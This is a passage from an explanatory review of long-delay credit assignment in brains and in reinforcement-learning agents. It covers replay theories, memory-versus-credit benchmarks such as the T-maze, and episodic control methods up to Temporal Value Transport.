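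In the direct condition, a classifier could identify which shape the person had chosen from activity during the outcome in the hippocampus and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. Earlier work had already shown that the lateral orbitofrontal cortex plays a causal role in credit assignment, since monkeys with damage there credit rewards to choices that did not produce them.

The indirect condition is the harder test because credit has to skip over a choice. In this condition, the classifier did not detect the responsible choice in any region. It did detect the choice still waiting for its outcome, in the frontal pole at the front of the brain. On trials where that signal was clear, the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus represented the choice more clearly when its outcome came. Witkowski and colleagues infer that the frontal pole maintains a pending choice while the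 person deals with something else. Lapses of attention could also produce this link if they weakened both signals on the same trials.

A second classifier, trained on scans of people looking at the shapes outside the task, was better at finding the responsible choice. When an outcome appeared, it detected the responsible shape in the left hippocampus, even when the indirect condition was analyzed alone. People whose orbitofrontal cortex represented that shape more clearly also assigned credit more precisely. The study had 20 participants and its first analysis found nothing in the indirect condition, so these results need to be replicated.

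The wait in the indirect condition was roughly 15 to 30 seconds. That is longer than the ten-second behavioural trace Lehmann and colleagues estimated, but short enough for people to keep one shape in mind, and they knew in advance that they would need it. The cook had no reason to keep her measuring in mind, so she had to recover it from episodic memory before she could blame it. The task did not require this kind of recall.

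### Updating values or rehearsing memories

Two accounts explain why the brain replays what it does, and only one of them involves passing value back.

Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that each replayed step updates one value, and that the brain replays steps in the order that will most improve its future choices. *Exploring replay* (2025) explains that the theory scores each possible update by multiplying its gain by its need. Gain is the extra reward the agent would collect on each visit to a state because the update changed its choice there. Need is the number of times the agent expects to visit that state, with sooner visits counting more.

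Suppose an agent in the key room values walking past the key at 2 and picking it up at 1. An update that raises the value of picking it up to 6.6 changes the agent's choice, so the gain is 4.6. If the need is 0.9, the update's score, gain times need, is about 4.1. The same rise would score zero in a corridor where the agent goes the same way regardless. After an unexpected reward, the gain is largest for the last choice before the reward. Once that choice's value is updated, the gain is largest for the choice before it, so replay runs backward. Before a run, need is greatest just ahead of the animal, so replay runs forward.

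Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, point out that, to know how useful an update will be, the brain would have to know its result before making it. Mattar and Daw meant their theory to identify which memories would be best to replay, not to explain how the brain finds them.

Zhou and colleagues' model links each place or picture to a slowly drifting context during waking experience, much as memory models that explain the effects of event boundaries do. It forms stronger links for salient items, such as a reward or something new. At rest, a cue from the surroundings calls up one item. That item brings back its context, which calls up another item that occurred near it, and so on, with a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step. When a rat is at the end of a track, replay starts from the last place and runs backward because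 the only neighbours lie behind it. A larger reward strengthens the links of that last place and so produces more backward replay, even though the model does not represent or calculate value.

The model also reproduces the preference for routes not taken. During rest, the rewarded end picture cues recall of the other routes that lead to it, which strengthens them. Afterwards the model favours the picture that leads to the rewarded end. Treating this as a choice assumes that people choose whatever comes to mind most strongly.

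On this account, replay would have trouble reaching the key. With a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step, a replay would almost never last 500 steps, but it would get through four links between events about two times in three. Replaying by event would therefore help a great deal if the links between events held. But Zhou and colleagues reset the context before each new run along a track and treat the pause between runs as an event boundary, so the end of one run is not linked to the start of the next. The rat experiments hardly test this, because most of the replays measured covered a single run of a few seconds.

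Both accounts predict reverse replay after a reward at the end of a track, so further demonstrations of it will not choose between them. Their predictions differ elsewhere:

| Situation | Replay ordered to improve choices | Replay driven by context and salience |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward at the end of a route with no choices | No change | More replay |
| Goal in the middle of an arm | Mostly reverse | Forward and reverse about equal |
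| A striking event without reward | No increase, unless it could change behaviour | An increase, as after a reward |
| Long practice at one task | Reverse replay falls faster than forward | Both fall together |

Existing results on the second and fourth rows favour the context model. Zhou and colleagues cite findings that rats replayed about equally in both directions when the goal lay partway along an arm, and that the share of reverse replay in rats held steady over eight sessions. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (2023) also supports the model, with evidence that people replayed routes they had not visited recently after feedback, which would help to preserve old memories more than to update values. In contrast, Liu and colleagues found stronger backward replay where it would bring more benefit, as Mattar and Daw's theory predicts.

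The first row offers the cleanest test. A rat would run along a closed corridor with no turnings, and the experimenter would vary only the reward at the end. If reverse replay rose with the reward, Mattar and Daw's ordering rule would be wrong, because no update could improve a choice the rat did not have. If replay stayed the same, reward could not be increasing it simply by being salient. The experimenter would need to check that the rats did not run faster for more food, as Kleinman and Foster's rats did, because running speed is a choice that an update could improve.

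That test would show how the brain selects memories for replay, but not whether replay changes values, because replay selected by context could still teach value to whatever brain region receives it. To test that, an experimenter could block ripples for a few minutes after a reward, then test the animal's choices and its memory of the routes separately. If replay passes value back, blocking it should make the animal choose badly even between routes it remembers, whereas if replay only strengthens memories, the animal should choose badly only where it has forgotten the way.

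## Tests of standard neural networks: remembering is not the same as assigning credit

Brain recordings rarely separate remembering an event from assigning credit to it, because the brain may do both within seconds. But researchers can test artificial neural networks on two nearly identical tasks, one that needs only memory and one that also needs credit assignment.

### Why a good memory does not credit an early action

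A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it at every step. The best-known kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has learned gates that control what it keeps. During training, a program measures the error in the network's output and works backward through every update to compute the gradient, which is used to change each weight. Each step backward multiplies the gradient by some factor. If that factor is 0.99, less than 1 per cent of the gradient remains after 500 steps, and if it is 1.01, the gradient grows about 145-fold.

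A transformer keeps its past inputs separate. At each step, it uses an operation called attention to compare the current input with the earlier ones and draw most on those that match best. Because attention connects a late step directly to an early one, the gradient doesn't have to pass through the steps in between.

Attention suits the colour-matching task because, when the agent picks the wrong colour, the gradient directly reaches the network's record of the coloured square. Training then improves how the network stores and looks up colours. In the key task, the agent only has to walk forward at the door, so it makes no wrong choice there for training to correct. Its mistake came 500 steps earlier, and the key affects the door only through the simulated world, which the gradient cannot pass through. The agent has to learn the key's value from later rewards, either from one total made noisy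 by random apple points or through a long chain of bootstrapped estimates.

Attention might still help indirectly. A transformer could learn at the door that a key in its history means 10 more points, then apply that rule at earlier steps, which would shorten the chain.

Training on all of a long run at once takes too much memory and computing time, so most programs cut runs into fixed-length segments. Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*, point out that the program then computes the gradient separately for each segment, so the gradient across a segment boundary is always zero. Suppose a program cuts the 520 steps of the key-and-door example into segments of 100, with the key in the first segment and the door in the sixth. Some programs pass the hidden state from one segment to the next, so information about the key can still reach the door.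 But an error at the door cannot change how the network stored the key. The program places the segment boundaries by counting steps, regardless of the events in the run.

### Measuring the two abilities separately

An earlier benchmark suite, bsuite, tested memory and credit assignment separately. Ni and colleagues went further by defining a length for each and building matched tasks that vary these lengths.

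They define memory length for rewards as the smallest *n* for which the last *n* observations and actions predict the next reward as well as the full history does. They define a similar length for predicting the next observation, and prove that an optimal policy needs no more history than the larger of the two.

The credit assignment length of an action is the number of steps before the best choice starts to pay off:

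c = the smallest n for which Gₙ(best action) > Gₙ(any worse action)

Here Gₙ is the expected total reward over the next *n* steps. The length for a whole task is the longest an agent meets while following an optimal policy. In the key-and-door example, picking up the key and walking past it lead to the same total reward until the agent gets the reward at the door, so *c* is about 500. The agent needs almost no memory to act well in that task, but it needs a long memory to predict whether the door will open, unless it can see that it is holding the key.

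Ni and colleagues' main test is a T-maze, a long corridor that ends in a junction, with a reward down one of the two arms. In the passive version, the agent sees at the first step which arm is correct. It receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule in the corridor, so every wrong move is penalized immediately. The memory length is the whole run, and the credit assignment length is 1. A perfect agent scores 1.0, and one that walks to the junction and guesses averages 0.5.

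In the active version, the sign is one step to the left of the starting point, away from the junction. The agent has to step left to read it, and that step earns nothing until the agent turns correctly at the end, so the credit assignment length is also the whole run. If an agent succeeds at the passive maze and fails at an active maze of the same length, the failure can't be due to a lack of memory.

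The researchers compared LSTMs with small transformers modelled on GPT-2, an early language model. They also used two apple tasks, both set on a grid that the agent sees as images. The table shows results averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Memory length | Credit assignment length | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | Whole run | 1 | Solved at every length from 50 to 1,500 | Worse than guessing from 250 |
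| Active T-maze | Whole run | Whole run | Failed at 250 | Failed at 250 |
| Key and door, with apples | Whole run, though acting well needs little | Whole run | Failed at 250 | Failed at 250 |
| Colour matching, with apples | Whole run | At most 18 | Close to guessing at long delays | Slightly worse |

Transformers assigned credit better than LSTMs at lengths of around 100. Networks with two or four layers did better than those with one at lengths up to 100 in the active maze and 120 in the key task, but not at longer lengths. Four layers did no better than two.

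Poor exploration could also explain the failures in the active maze, since an agent that never steps left to read the sign can't learn to credit that step. Ni and colleagues reject this explanation because the agents' scores show that they reached the junction. The scores are good evidence that the agents could walk the corridor, but they don't show how often the agents had read the sign first.

### Does the result still hold?

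The closest repeat comes from Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*. They trained agents on both mazes at lengths from 200 to 600, using the same learning rule as Ni and colleagues. Their own network has a much simpler memory than a transformer. It turns each step into a list of numbers and adds the lists together:

mₜ = E(x₁) + E(x₂) + … + E(xₜ)

Here *x* is one step of experience (the state, action, reward and next state), and *E* is a small network that learns to encode it. Every past step, however old, contributes directly to the memory.

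The transformer again had a perfect score in the passive maze at every length and a lower score in the active one. The summed memory continued to score well in both. An LSTM matched the summed memory in the active maze up to a length of 400, well past the point where Ni and colleagues' LSTMs had failed, but its score fell at 600.

So a length of 250 is not a fixed limit, and the choice of network affects credit assignment more than the earlier results suggested. But Hwang and colleagues reported the better of only two training runs. They also changed the maze by telling the agent its coordinates, replacing the penalty, putting a false sign at the start and blocking movement toward the junction on the first step. Blocking that step may make it easier for the agent to discover the detour.

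A sum also discards order, which would be a serious handicap in many other tasks. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, built an endless T-maze where each new corridor has a new sign that overrides the last, so an agent has to know which sign is most recent. Older recurrent networks did better than transformers, which often failed at anything beyond simple retention. The recurrent networks have gates that can learn to forget, while the transformers had no explicit way to do so. The reward follows each turn directly, so this benchmark tests memory, not credit assignment over long delays.

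Some newer results that seem to contradict Ni and colleagues may come from tasks with short delays. *RLBenchNet* (2025) compares several architectures on tasks that include DoorKey, in which an agent must fetch a key to get through a door. The study describes DoorKey as complex credit assignment. Transformer-XL, which keeps activity from earlier segments available for attention, and Mamba, a recurrent design that can process a long sequence in parallel, both did well on it. But the grid is only eight cells by eight, and a competent agent can get from the key to the goal in about two dozen steps. Ni and colleagues also found that transformers helped at such short lengths.

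Researchers still accept the finding that remembering and assigning credit are separate abilities, as *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) does in its review of earlier work. The evidence since 2023 supports this distinction but is too thin to say how far current networks can assign credit, partly because there is no common test. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in training language models, describes papers whose tasks, models and training methods differ so much that comparing them is nearly impossible.

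### A network that learned when to consult its memories

None of these tests gave the network a store of separate records that it could consult selectively. Lu and colleagues (2022) built a network with such a store in *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, to explain why people seem to store and recall memories at some moments and not others.

In their task, an event is a sequence of 16 moments, each with four possible states. In a visit to a coffee shop, for example, the states might include who is serving, the barista's mood and which drink comes. Hidden facts about the situation determine each state, so sunny weather might mean a cheerful barista. At each moment the network receives one randomly chosen fact and must predict the next state. A correct prediction earns a reward, a wrong one earns a penalty, and "don't know" earns neither. When the network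 hasn't yet received the fact it needs, it can only predict the state reliably by recalling an earlier event in the same situation.

The main network is an LSTM, and each episodic memory is a copy of its internal state at one moment. Retrieval works in four steps:

1. The network compares its current state with every stored copy.
2. It multiplies each similarity by the value of a gate, which it controls itself. A gate value of zero switches retrieval off.
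3. The copies compete, so that strong matches suppress weak ones.
4. The network adds a weighted mixture of the copies to its current state.

The researchers trained the gate through reward, and it learned to open mainly when the network was uncertain. The gate stayed more nearly closed when the network still had the relevant facts in its working state. If the researchers had wiped that state between two related events, the network opened the gate and soon predicted almost perfectly. When errors carried a higher penalty, the network waited longer before retrieving, so it saw more facts that helped it pick out the right memory. After a wipe, it answered "don't know" 15.8 per cent of the time when the penalty was 4 points and 0.3 per cent of the time when there was no penalty. It was also more cautious when its memories resembled one another. It retrieved less when a state was almost always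 the same, since it could usually guess correctly.

Lu and colleagues then found that networks predicted better when they stored one memory at the end of each event than when they also stored one halfway through. The halfway memory contained fewer facts, but it often won the competition for retrieval early in the next event. This happened because the LSTM's state also reflects how far through an event it is, so its state at the start of one event is more like its state in the middle of another than at the end. Halfway memories of different events were also easier to confuse. Storing both memories was still worse when the networks did so throughout training, so the disadvantage wasn't just a result of unfamiliar conditions.

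A memory made at the end of an event is the most complete, which gives a reason for the extra hippocampal activity at event boundaries. The study did not test storing memories at every moment, as Hung and colleagues' agent does, or only halfway through an event.

The researchers set the event boundaries, the storage times and the strength of the competition by hand. The network learned only how to encode what it saw, when to retrieve and what to predict. The researchers rewarded each prediction immediately, so the network never had to credit an action from an earlier event, and its memories had no values to revise.

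### What stands in the way

Unrelated rewards can spoil even a test of pure memory. In Ni and colleagues' colour-matching task, the reward for the right colour comes soon after the choice, yet transformers that could remember a sign for 1,500 steps in the T-maze did little better than guessing among three colours. The unrelated rewards, from apples, made up a growing share of the total as the delay grew, and the transformers mostly got better at collecting them. For a distant action such as picking up the key, the apples also add noise to the return, as the signal-to-noise calculation showed. Credit assignment length doesn't capture this difficulty because it counts only steps, so it is the same for three rooms of apples as for three empty rooms.

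Truncated gradients are a separate obstacle, and a cue one step outside a model's window can be enough to cause failure. *Decision Titan* (2026) includes a small T-maze in which the agent had to use a cue from six steps earlier. A standard Decision Transformer, which learns to choose actions from recorded runs, could see only five steps and failed. A version with an added memory that keeps learning while the agent acts solved the maze with the same five-step window.

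Cutting the gradient does little harm if the network forgets quickly. *Truncated backpropagation through time induces a two-sided gradient turnpike property* (2026) proves that, for networks whose memory fades exponentially, the error from cutting shrinks exponentially with distance from the edges of the window. But a network that has to remember the key for 500 steps can't forget that quickly. In one of the models that Morad and colleagues examined, about 90 per cent of the estimated value came from outside the segment, where training could not correct it. Longer windows reach further back, but *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they make gradient estimates vary widely, which can slow learning.

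The decision to store something may get no learning signal, but sometimes this doesn't matter. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave recurrent networks random weights, froze them and trained only the layers around them. These networks still recalled cues over hundreds of steps and matched fully trained ones on most tasks, with 47 to 70 per cent fewer weights to train. A random network mixes its inputs into its state, and the layers that read the state learn to pick out what they need. However, Wang and colleagues note that frozen networks failed at tasks that required counting in earlier work by others.

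Lu and colleagues give two reasons why their network did not learn when to store. A memory's usefulness becomes clear only long after it is stored, and a good storage policy brings little reward until the network can also retrieve well. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) makes storage an action that reward can train. Its agent has room for a fixed number of observations, and at each step it chooses both how to move and which observation to discard. With room for only two observations, agents trained in a passive T-maze of length 16 turned the right way every time in one a million steps long. But a storage choice gets no training signal until the reward arrives, so storage becomes another credit assignment problem. With the memory size fixed, learning what to keep became harder in proportion to the delay.

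None of the networks in this section learned event boundaries from reward. Lu and colleagues marked the boundaries themselves. The program of Franklin and colleagues finds its own boundaries, but it uses prediction errors and has no rewards. The agent in *Memo* (2025) summarises its recent experience after a set number of steps. On a navigation task, agents trained with random intervals between summaries did better in unfamiliar buildings than agents with fixed intervals did in the buildings they had trained in. This is a reason not to rely on one interval, but random intervals, like fixed ones, ignore the content of the experience.

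These networks also need a great deal of data. On robot-control tasks that require only a short memory, Ni and colleagues' transformers mostly learned more slowly than LSTMs over 1.5 million steps. Lu and colleagues found reinforcement learning alone too inefficient, so they first trained their network by showing it the correct predictions. How a network carries memory forward also affects how long it must train. In a T-maze experiment in *Memo*, an agent that carried memory forward only by repeatedly rewriting a summary took ten times as long to reach a perfect average score as agents that could attend directly to earlier memories, and it never held that score for three checkpoints in a row. Hwang and colleagues allowed 80,000 training episodes for each maze, or about 48 million steps at a length of 600, to learn to read one sign and make one turn.

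## Simulated agents that store values with past experiences

The networks in the last section recorded what had happened but not how well it had turned out. Another family of agents records both. When such an agent meets a situation like an earlier one, it looks up what followed each action and picks the action with the best record. A single success can then change its behaviour in the next run, whereas a network that learns in small steps may need thousands.

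### Copying what worked

Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan proposed this strategy in 2007 and called it episodic control. In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) argued that an animal in a new place could recall an occasion that went well and do the same again, which takes only one good experience. Planning ahead takes time and working memory, and learning values by repetition takes more experience than the animal has had. Recall would serve as a rough guide until the slower learning caught up. In some tasks recall is always the better guide. For example, a bird that hides food should remember the exact spot rather than search wherever food tends to be.

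Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw's 2017 proposal uses memories to estimate a value rather than to copy a sequence of actions. According to the summary in *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018), the agent retrieves a sample of memories and averages the returns that followed. If an action led to 10, 5 and 0 points on three occasions, an agent that averages them will value it at 5, while an agent that copies its best experience will value it at 10.

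### Model-Free Episodic Control

Blundell and colleagues built an agent that copies its best experiences in video games, working only from the images on the screen. It keeps a separate table for each action and goes through four steps:

1. It shrinks the current image to a short list of numbers. In one version it multiplies the image by a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves how far apart any two images are.
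2. It looks for that list in each action's table. If the list is there, the agent reads off the stored value. If not, it averages the values of the nearest entries, 11 of them in Atari games and 50 in three-dimensional mazes.
3. It takes the action with the highest value, except for one step in 200, when it acts at random.
4. At the end of the training episode, it works back from the last step to the first, adds up the reward that followed each step, and updates the table.

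The update rule is

Q(s, a) ← the larger of Q(s, a) and R

where *R* is the return from that step to the end of the run. A state that is new to the table simply gets *R*.

A stored value can only rise. If a gamble wins 100 points once and then loses 99 times, its stored value stays at 100. Blundell and colleagues accept this because they designed the method for environments with little randomness, and a version that stored the latest return did worse in their early tests. They also compare the backward pass to the reverse replay that Foster and Wilson found in rats. The similarity is limited, because the agent updates every step from its complete return, never from another estimate.

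In 2016 this agent initially learned faster than the leading neural-network agents on all five Atari games tested, though some of them later overtook it on two. Atari games suit a table because each game started from one of thirty positions and was deterministic after that. Between 10 and 60 per cent of the agent's lookups found an exact match. In the mazes, fewer than 0.1 per cent did, so the agent had to rely on averaging the values of similar states. On a level with apples to collect and lemons to avoid, it still took under 3 million frames to reach a score that a standard agent needed more than 40 million to match. In a maze with one apple and three lemons at its four ends, the standard agent's average score never rose above zero, while the episodic agent's did after 20 to 30 million frames.

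### Neural Episodic Control

*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) kept the separate store for each action but changed how the agent compares states and what it stores. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. Because the network is trained using reward, it can learn to emphasise a few important pixels that a random matrix would treat like any others.

To value an action, the agent finds the 50 nearest records and averages them, giving closer ones more weight:

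weight = 1 / (squared distance + 0.001)

Suppose only two records are near, with squared distances of 0.009 and 0.099 and values of 10 and −1. Their weights are 100 and 10, so the estimate is (100 × 10 − 10 × 1) / 110 = 9.

The value the agent writes down is no longer the full return. It adds up the discounted rewards of the next 100 steps and then bootstraps, using its own best estimate for the state it has reached:

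Q_N = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹⁹r₉₉ + γ¹⁰⁰ max Q(s₁₀₀, a′)

If the state is already stored, the agent moves the old value partway toward the new one, so values can fall as well as rise.

The scores below are the agents' medians across 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. Both comparison agents are versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to predict action values from randomly chosen past steps. Prioritised replay picks more surprising steps more often.

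| Frames of play | DQN | DQN with prioritised replay | Model-Free Episodic Control | Neural Episodic Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7 | −2.4 | 12.8 | 16.7 |
| 10 million | 15.7 | 22.4 | 45.4 | 54.6 |
| 40 million (185 hours) | 52.7 | 89.0 | 61.9 | 83.3 |

Stored values helped most when experience was scarce, though later agents have far surpassed all of these scores. Pritzel and colleagues changed several things at once, and they only speculate that the store, the 100-step returns and the learned comparison all contributed. *A Complementary Learning Systems Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) objects that such agents act on the episodic estimate alone. Lengyel and Dayan had described a stopgap to use while a slower learner caught up, but these agents have no slower estimate to weigh against their memories.

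The store has to outlast a training episode for this to work. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019) describes the Memory Recall Agent, which also averages its nearest records, but those records hold network activity instead of values, and the agent erases them after every episode. It can use them to find a goal it saw earlier in the same episode, but not to look up what an action earned in a previous one.

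### What the key and the apples receive

Suppose an agent with Model-Free Episodic Control opens the door in the key-and-door example. With no discounting, as in the Atari tests, it records for each step the sum of all the points still to come. The agent adds the door's 10 points to the records for picking up the key and for every apple and wrong turn on the way. The key's record also includes about 540 points from the apples in the three rooms.

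If the apples were worth nothing, this would work well. After one success, the agent would store a value of 10 for picking up the key, and after every run without the key it would store a value of 0 for walking past it. With the apples, the agent has to detect a 10-point difference between totals that have a standard deviation of about 43 across runs.

Taking the maximum makes this harder. Suppose the agent has walked past the key in 100 runs and picked it up in one. If the apple totals follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 runs will typically score about 650 points and the run with the key about 550. The table then ranks walking past higher. Even after 100 runs of each kind, it would rank picking up the key higher only about 65 per cent of the time. An agent that averaged its returns would at least improve with practice, but it would need about 150 runs of each kind before the gap between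 the averages was twice its standard error.

Neural Episodic Control reduces this noise by counting only 100 steps of real reward and then adding a stored estimate of what follows. Credit for the door then reaches the key in about five links, placed at fixed intervals rather than at events, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the door is still worth only 0.07 there. The stored estimate causes a more serious problem. A hundred steps after the key, the agent is in the first apple room, and it takes its estimate from records of similar images. If the screen doesn't show whether the agent has the key, those records come from runs with and without it. The agent then gets the same estimate whether it picked up the key or walked past it, so it can't learn which was better. A full return avoids this problem because it includes the reward the agent actually received at the door.

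### Passing value back through a stored run

*Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (Lee, Choi and Chung, 2018) adds a backward sweep through stored runs to a DQN. Its simplest example is a corridor of four states with a reward at the end and one stored run of five steps. A backward sweep finds the best path in five updates, while an agent that updates on randomly chosen steps from the run needs more than 40 to find it with near certainty.

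On Atari games, a full sweep made the values far too high. Successive screens differ by only a few pixels, so the network gives them similar values, and an overestimate at one step inflates the step before. Lee and colleagues therefore blend the value coming back along the run with the network's existing estimate:

yₖ = rₖ + γ max Q̃(sₖ₊₁, a)

Q̃(sₖ₊₁, aₖ₊₁) = β yₖ₊₁ + (1 − β) Q(sₖ₊₁, aₖ₊₁)

Here *y*ₖ is the target for step *k*, *Q* is the network's estimate, and *a*ₖ₊₁ is the action the agent took next. For every other action, *Q̃* is the network's estimate. The agent does a full sweep when β is 1 and ordinary one-step learning when β is 0.

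After 10 million frames, the agent with β at 0.5 averaged 254 per cent of human level across 49 games, compared with 134 per cent for a plain DQN. The medians, which a few very high scores can't distort, were 52 and 40 per cent. In mazes where half the squares could be walls, an agent that did the full sweep, with β at 1, typically took a path 2.3 times the shortest one halfway through training, compared with 3.1 times for full-run returns and 16.6 times for one-step learning. In the most open mazes, full-run returns did slightly better than the sweep.

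The blend makes learning much slower over long delays. If the network fitted its targets exactly after every sweep, value would move back 1/(1 − β) steps per sweep on average. With β at 0.5, that is two steps, so the door's value would need about 250 sweeps to reach the key, compared with 500 for one-step learning and one for a full sweep. Lee and colleagues also trained 11 networks with different values of β and repeatedly copied the best one. In the game Breakout, the best network's β started near 1, when rewards were rare, and settled around 0.5.

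Passing value back does not help an agent that never earns a reward. Lee and colleagues' agents scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player fetches keys to open doors.

### Joining runs where their states meet

A sweep through one run can teach the agent only what happened after each step of that run, apart from whatever the network has already learned from others. Zhu, Lin and colleagues made the connections between runs explicit in 2020, in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning with Associative Memory*. Their agent builds a graph in which every stored state is a node and every stored step is a link to the next state. It then works backward through its runs and applies

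Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum covers every action that any run has tried in *s′*. As *HG2P* (2024) explains, the same state may occur in several runs, and each shared state lets value pass from one run to another.

Suppose that in one run the agent picks up the key but runs out of time in the third apple room. In another, it enters the key room from the other side, picks up the key and opens the door. Ignoring reward from the apples, Model-Free Episodic Control would give picking up the key in the first run a value of zero. If both runs pass through the same state in the second apple room, the graph carries the door's 10 points from the second run back to the key pickup in the first.

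How well the graph assigns credit depends on how it matches states across runs. If the state doesn't show whether the agent has the key, a run that skipped the key joins the successful run at the same node, and the graph passes the 10 points back to walking past the key as well. Exact matching can also join too few runs. In a world as varied as the three-dimensional mazes, two runs would almost never reach the same state, and the graph would split into separate chains.

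Hu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced exact matches with learned similarity, because a simulated robot with continuous movements never visits the same state twice. A neural network learns to predict the stored values, so a value learned in one run affects its estimates for similar states in others. The agent then sweeps back through each run with the rule

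Rₜ = rₜ + γ max(Rₜ₊₁, Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁))

At every step, the agent keeps the higher of two values, the reward from the rest of the run or the network's estimate based on similar experiences. The early steps of a run that started well but ended badly can therefore still get credit.

Taking the maximum at every step can overestimate values. If the network's estimates at 500 steps had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the largest would typically be about three points too high, and the sweep would pass that error back to the key. Hu and colleagues use two sets of estimates, one to choose where along the run to switch to the network's estimate and the other to supply the value at that point. They prove that this doesn't overestimate on average if the estimates are unbiased and independent. When they removed this safeguard, the agent severely overestimated values and performed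 worse, especially on a task with a simulated humanoid. The full method beat the other agents on most of the robot tasks and several versions of DQN on six Atari games.

Their guarantee is weak for worlds with some randomness. If luck can raise a return by at most μ above the expected return of the best policy, the agent's shortfall is at most 2μ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 that is 200μ, so if luck can add one point, as random apples easily could, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 200 points.

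Recent work has focused on how the agent recognises a state. *HG2P* rebuilds the graph from the runs with the highest returns. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) has a language model add meaning to the agent's description of a state, because people store their experiences with prior knowledge and not as raw images. A description that included "carrying a key" would distinguish runs in which the agent collected the key from runs in which it didn't. The agent in *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) stores one vector for each trajectory, which might also separate these runs, since the vector could reflect whether the path went by way of the key. Agents built entirely on language models instead attach values to written memories.

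A trajectory is a larger unit than a single state, but none of these methods finds event boundaries. They move value between time steps and join trajectories at states that look alike.

### Estimating value by sampling memories

An agent could also store memories without values and work out an action's value when it has to choose. Corey Zhou's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Control with Episodic Mechanisms* (2024), builds such an account on the temporal context model, which uses the same kind of drifting context as Pu and colleagues' account of order memory.

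The link to value runs through the successor representation, the table *M* of expected later states that Kahn and colleagues used to model people's reaction times. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review work showing that the context model can learn such a table. A state's value is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where *R*(*s′*) is the reward in state *s′*. In a task that never ends, the entries in each row of *M* add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying them by 1 − γ turns them into probabilities, so an agent can estimate the sum by recalling states at random with those probabilities, averaging their rewards and dividing by 1 − γ. Zhou shows that independent samples give an estimate that is right on average. If each recalled item instead changes the context for the next recall, the samples follow one another like an imagined path into the future.

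With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent at the key would recall the door only about once in 15,000 attempts. A discount factor of 0.9 at each event boundary gives the door the same value at the key as one of 0.99916 at each step. But the agent would recall the door about once in 14 attempts if it sampled whole events, and once in 1,800 if it sampled steps, because there are far fewer events than steps to choose from. (Recalls that fall beyond the end of the run count as recalling nothing.)

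Zhou's final model adds a hierarchy of events. In simulations, it predicts where people mark boundaries in a video, their weaker memory for order across a boundary, and adaptive choices based on event representations. However, the dissertation's two experiments with people tested the basic version without the hierarchy.

When the simulated agent opens the door, no stored value changes. The benefit comes in a later run, if the agent stands in front of the key and happens to recall the door. Sampling can also run backward if recalling an item restores the context in which the agent first met it. After recalling the door, the agent could then recall the key, which came before it. But recalling the key would not by itself raise its value. That would require a further step that revalues the memory, as in Temporal Value Transport.

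## Simulated agents that send value back along retrieved memories

If an agent recalls the key while it stands at the door, the retrieved memory points to a moment that may deserve credit. Hung and colleagues' Temporal Value Transport (TVT) uses this. Whenever the agent retrieves an old memory strongly enough, TVT adds a share of the value at the time of retrieval to the reward at the remembered step. Meinert and colleagues point out that TVT links retrieval and credit assignment within one architecture. Unlike the stores in the last section, TVT's memory holds no values. TVT changes the rewards, and the agent learns from them in the usual way.

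### How one transfer works

TVT needs an agent that can search its own past. At every step, the agent compresses the current image, its last action and reward, and what it has just recalled into 200 numbers, and writes them to a new row of its memory. An LSTM then produces three queries, each with a read strength β. For each query, the agent finds the 50 most similar rows and turns their similarities *c* into weights that add up to 1:

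wᵢ = exp(βcᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βcⱼ)

Suppose a query matches the key step with a similarity of 0.9 and each of 49 other steps with a similarity of 0.1. The key step gets about 9 per cent of the weight at a read strength of 2, half at 4.9, and 98 per cent at 10.

The agent also learns to reconstruct each image, action and reward from the 200 numbers, so the memory keeps details that may matter only later. In the colour-matching task, where the agent sees the square without searching for it, an agent with the same memory but no reconstruction did worse. The full agent needed roughly the same number of training episodes whether the apple phase lasted 0 or 60 seconds.

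After each run, the learning program applies TVT to each query separately:

1. It ignores any read that falls most heavily on a memory less than 25 steps old.
2. It finds each remaining stretch in which the read strength reaches a threshold of 2, and picks the step *t′* where the strength peaks.
3. For every step *t* more than 25 steps before *t′*, it changes the reward:

rₜ ← rₜ + α w[t] V(t′ + 1)

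Here *w*[*t*] is the weight on the memory from step *t*, and α is the transport factor, set to 0.9. *V*(*t′* + 1) is the agent's value estimate one step after the read, the first estimate that can use what the agent recalled. The 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds, equal 1/(1 − γ), where γ = 0.96 is the agent's discount factor. Ordinary learning can handle delays that short, so TVT doesn't send value back over them.

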